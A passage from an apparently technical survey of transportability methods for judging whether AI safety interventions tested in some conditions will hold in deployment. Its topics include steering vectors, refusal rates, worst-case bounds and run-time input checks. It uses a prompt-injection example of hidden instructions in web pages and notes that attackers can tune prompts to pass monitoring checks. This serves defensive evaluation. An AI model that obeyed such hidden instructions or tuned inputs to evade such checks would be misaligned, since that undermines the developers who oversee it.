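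They first tested the method on simulated data with two sources. The table gives the error rates of three classifiers.

| What the classifier relies on | Error in the sources | Worst error found in a target |
|---|---|---|
| The label's causes and a feature whose mechanism may change | 1% and 4% | About 90% |
| The label's causes alone | 20% | About 20% |
| An effect of the label whose mechanism doesn't change | 3% and 5% | About 5% |

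Even 90% is too low an estimate of the first classifier's worst-case error. The classifier is wrong exactly when a certain noise variable equals 1, and the diagram allows this almost always in the target, so the true worst case is close to 100%. The theoretical guarantee applies to the true maximum, but a search by gradual adjustment can stop below it and make a classifier look safer than it is.

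In the second test, a classifier had to sort images of handwritten digits into those below five and the rest. The digits' colour agreed with the correct label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, but could have any relation to it in the target. A classifier with ordinary training had a worst-case error of about 95%. Two training methods meant to make classifiers more robust gave 90% and 65%, still worse than guessing. A classifier that saw the images without colour had a worst-case error of 25%.

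A probe that detects harmful requests partly by their topic resembles the classifier that relied on colour. If the diagram allows the relation between topic and harm to change, the method can bound how badly the probe might do. But if the developer wrongly leaves out the arrow that represents this possible change, the bound will be too optimistic, and the mistake may not show up in the test data.

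*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) uses partial transportability to choose between interventions. If one steering vector would raise refusals by 20 to 35 points in deployment and another by 5 to 15, a developer can discard the second without testing it there. The paper also uses the fact that putting some variables off limits can't improve the best achievable result. It corrects the assumptions of a proposition in an earlier version by requiring a group of variables to be ancestral within a larger group, so no other variable in the larger group may influence it. The correction matters because the paper's guarantee for learning in the target holds only if the bounds carried over from the sources are valid.

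### Combining several sets of tests

Two sets of tests can sometimes justify a prediction that neither justifies alone. Suppose a research assistant will be released with a new model and a new search engine, and a steering vector is meant to stop it from obeying malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The developer has two sets of results (the numbers are invented):

- With the new model and the old search engine, 8% of searches returned a page with hidden instructions. On those pages, the vector reduced the rate at which the model obeyed from 30% to 10%.
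- With the old model and the new search engine, only 3% of searches returned such a page.

The first tests overstate how common malicious pages will be, and the second used the wrong model. Combining their results gives a prediction that the vector will prevent the assistant from obeying hidden instructions in 0.03 × 20% = 0.6% of searches, compared with 1.6% in the first tests. In the selection diagram for the first tests, S points at the page but not at the reply, and the reverse is true for the second. The prediction also requires malicious pages to be equally persuasive in both sets of tests and the two models to write similar search queries.

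*On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2025) allows any combination of experiments and observations from several sources. The general approach is to split a causal model into factors, one for each group of variables connected by hidden common causes, and to take each factor from a source where all its mechanisms match the target.

If no single source matches a whole factor, the result may be only a bound. Jalaldoust and colleagues give an example with two variables, x and y, and a hidden common cause. One source has the target's mechanism for x and the other has its mechanism for y, but neither shows how the hidden cause would connect them in the target. A simple classifier had error rates of about 11% and 6% in the two sources, but its error in the target could be as high as 18%.

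A mechanism can also reappear in a different place. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, describe a label that equals x₁ − x₂ in the source and x₃ − x₂ in the target, apart from noise. No statistical relation between the inputs and the label holds in both, but a learner that knows which inputs matter can learn subtraction from the source and apply it in the target. They also combined maximum, minimum and subtraction, each learned separately, to calculate greatest common divisors. With a small sample from the target, a learner can search for the right combination without being given the diagram. The learner adapts quickly if a short combination is enough and slowly if no source contains the required mechanism. The theory assumes no hidden common causes.

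This suggests testing individual steps as well as complete tasks. If a suite only measures whether the final report is correct, its results can't be separated by step when one tool changes.

### Features that always change together

A large and varied test suite can still leave an effect undetermined. Suppose a refusal vector was tested in two suites, one with the standard system prompt and no tools, and the other with a custom system prompt and tools. The product will use the standard system prompt with tools, a combination neither suite tested.

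| System prompt | Tools | Rise in the refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 20 points (tested) |
| Custom | Yes | 32 points (tested) |
| Standard | Yes | 22 to 30 points (predicted) |

The tests show that the two changes together add 12 points, but not how much each contributes. The prediction is based on the assumptions that their contributions add up and that neither can change the effect by more than 10 points. Tools can then contribute at most 10 points, and must contribute at least 2 because the system prompt can supply at most 10 of the 12. Without the 10-point limit, tools might add 40 points while the system prompt subtracts 28.

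Running more prompts in either suite wouldn't narrow this range. A third suite with tools and the standard prompt would resolve the uncertainty, and a fourth with a custom prompt and no tools would test whether the contributions are additive. The problem is easy to miss because both suites can match deployment exactly in topic, language and length.

Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, analyse this problem for trials in different places. They used seven trials of microcredit, each in a different country, and tried to predict the effect on household revenue in one country from the other six. Six countries provide at most five independent comparisons, but the model had nine terms for interest rates, loan sizes and how lenders promoted the loans. Boyarsky and colleagues therefore added three restrictions:

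- No term could have an effect larger than a set limit.
- A higher interest rate couldn't make access to credit more beneficial.
- No squared term or interaction could matter more than any of the direct effects.

| Country left out | Measured effect | Predicted range with all three restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 79.8 | 37.1 to 127.3 |
| Morocco | 80.9 | −1,653.1 to 4,763.4 |

The prediction for Bosnia is fragile. Nearly all of its precision came from the third restriction, and a milder version of that restriction left the sign uncertain, as did removing any one of the six source countries. Allowing for sampling error widened the range to between −1,069.6 and 1,407.0, and in four of seven ways of splitting the data no model satisfied all the restrictions. Morocco's lending conditions differed from those in the other countries in ways that the trials hardly covered, and the wide range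 correctly reflects that.

### Predicting only the sign

A researcher may only need to know whether an effect will be positive. Egami and Hartman, whose framework an earlier section used to describe the target, propose a test for this. The researcher deliberately varies the units, treatments, outcomes or contexts and measures the effect in each variation. The main assumption is that the effect in the target lies between the smallest and largest true effects in these variations. Under this assumption, if those true effects are all positive, the effect in the target must be positive too.

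The test begins with a one-sided p-value for each variation, which is the probability of a result at least as positive as the one observed if the true effect were zero or negative. The researcher sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the first by K, the second by K − 1, and so on. For example, tests of a steering vector on four kinds of prompt might give the following results.

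| Claim | p-value | Multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one effect is positive | 0.001 | 4 | 0.004 |
| At least two are positive | 0.004 | 3 | 0.012 |
| At least three are positive | 0.010 | 2 | 0.020 |
| All four are positive | 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 |

If a result is smaller than the one above it, the researcher uses the one above. At the usual 5% level, the data support at least three positive effects, but not the fourth, so the researcher can't yet conclude that the effect will be positive in deployment and should run more prompts of the fourth kind.

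This test doesn't require a model of how the variations differ from deployment, but the variations must be extreme enough that deployment falls between them. Four sets of English prompts without tools might all give positive effects and reveal nothing about tool use in Korean. *AExGym* (2024), a collection of test problems for methods of choosing experiments, includes the task of picking a few trial sites from which to guess the sign of the effect at the others. With only a few sites, picking them at random worked better than a standard method for optimal design. This result comes from one dataset, but it suggests caution about relying on a formula to choose a handful of test conditions.

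### Rare harms

A narrow bound on an average effect does not rule out serious harm from a rare kind of request. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, and 0.01% of them are of a kind the tests omitted. A vector raises the refusal rate by 40 points on all other requests, but makes the model comply with every request of the omitted kind, all of which it would otherwise have refused. The average rise is still 39.986 points, but the model gives 100 dangerous answers a day.

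Weighting failures by their severity doesn't solve the problem. If one of these answers is a million times as bad as an ordinary failure, the worst-case bound has to allow for harm equal to 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 ordinary failures per request. The range is then too wide to help anyone decide whether to release the model.

The developer also can't rely on the untested share staying small, because once somebody publishes a prompt that works, many people may send it. For severe harms, the worst result for any kind of input therefore matters more than an average over the expected mix of inputs.

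### Checking inputs at run time

A developer can also narrow the claim while the model is running, by using software to check whether each input falls within the tested conditions and relying on the mechanistic finding only when it does. Other inputs can go to a human reviewer or to a more restricted version of the product. The simplest check compares the input with a list of tested languages, tools and prompt lengths. Another measures how far the model's activations are from those recorded in the tests. Counterfactual simulation, described earlier, is more demanding because it tests, for each prompt, whether the variable in the high-level model still produces the expected answer.

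Suppose 10% of inputs are of untested kinds, and the check flags 95% of these and 5% of the rest. It flags 14% of all inputs, and only about 0.6% of those that pass are of untested kinds. If the ablation still lowers refusals by 0.215 on the tested kinds that pass, the worst-case range for all passing inputs is about 0.208 to 0.220, compared with 0.0935 to 0.2935 without the check. The developer has to make a separate case for the safety of the flagged inputs.

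The weak point is the 95%, which the developer can measure only on kinds of untested input that somebody has thought of. A check can miss others for several reasons:

- The relevant feature may be one that nobody recorded. As Huang points out, whether overlap fails doesn't depend on which traits researchers measured, so a check on the measured ones can pass when it shouldn't.
- Each feature may be familiar while the combination is new. If the tests included long prompts and prompts with tools, a simple list will accept a long prompt with tools even if no test had both.
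- Activations may look ordinary overall but differ in a small component that matters. A distance measure that adds up differences across thousands of dimensions can easily overlook one of them.
- Attackers can adjust a prompt until it passes.

A check can also be too sensitive. If every test prompt has cues that reveal it as a test, a check that detects those cues will flag nearly all real traffic for lacking them. A developer who then excludes the cues from the check is assuming that they don't affect the mechanism.

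To estimate how much the check misses, the developer can leave one kind of input, such as all prompts in one language, out of the reference data and see how many of those prompts the check flags. Running the intervention on a random sample of the inputs that pass is a more direct test, though it will usually miss the rarest failures. In long conversations, the software has to repeat the check at every turn, because an exchange that starts with a familiar question can move well outside the tested conditions after a few replies or a web search.
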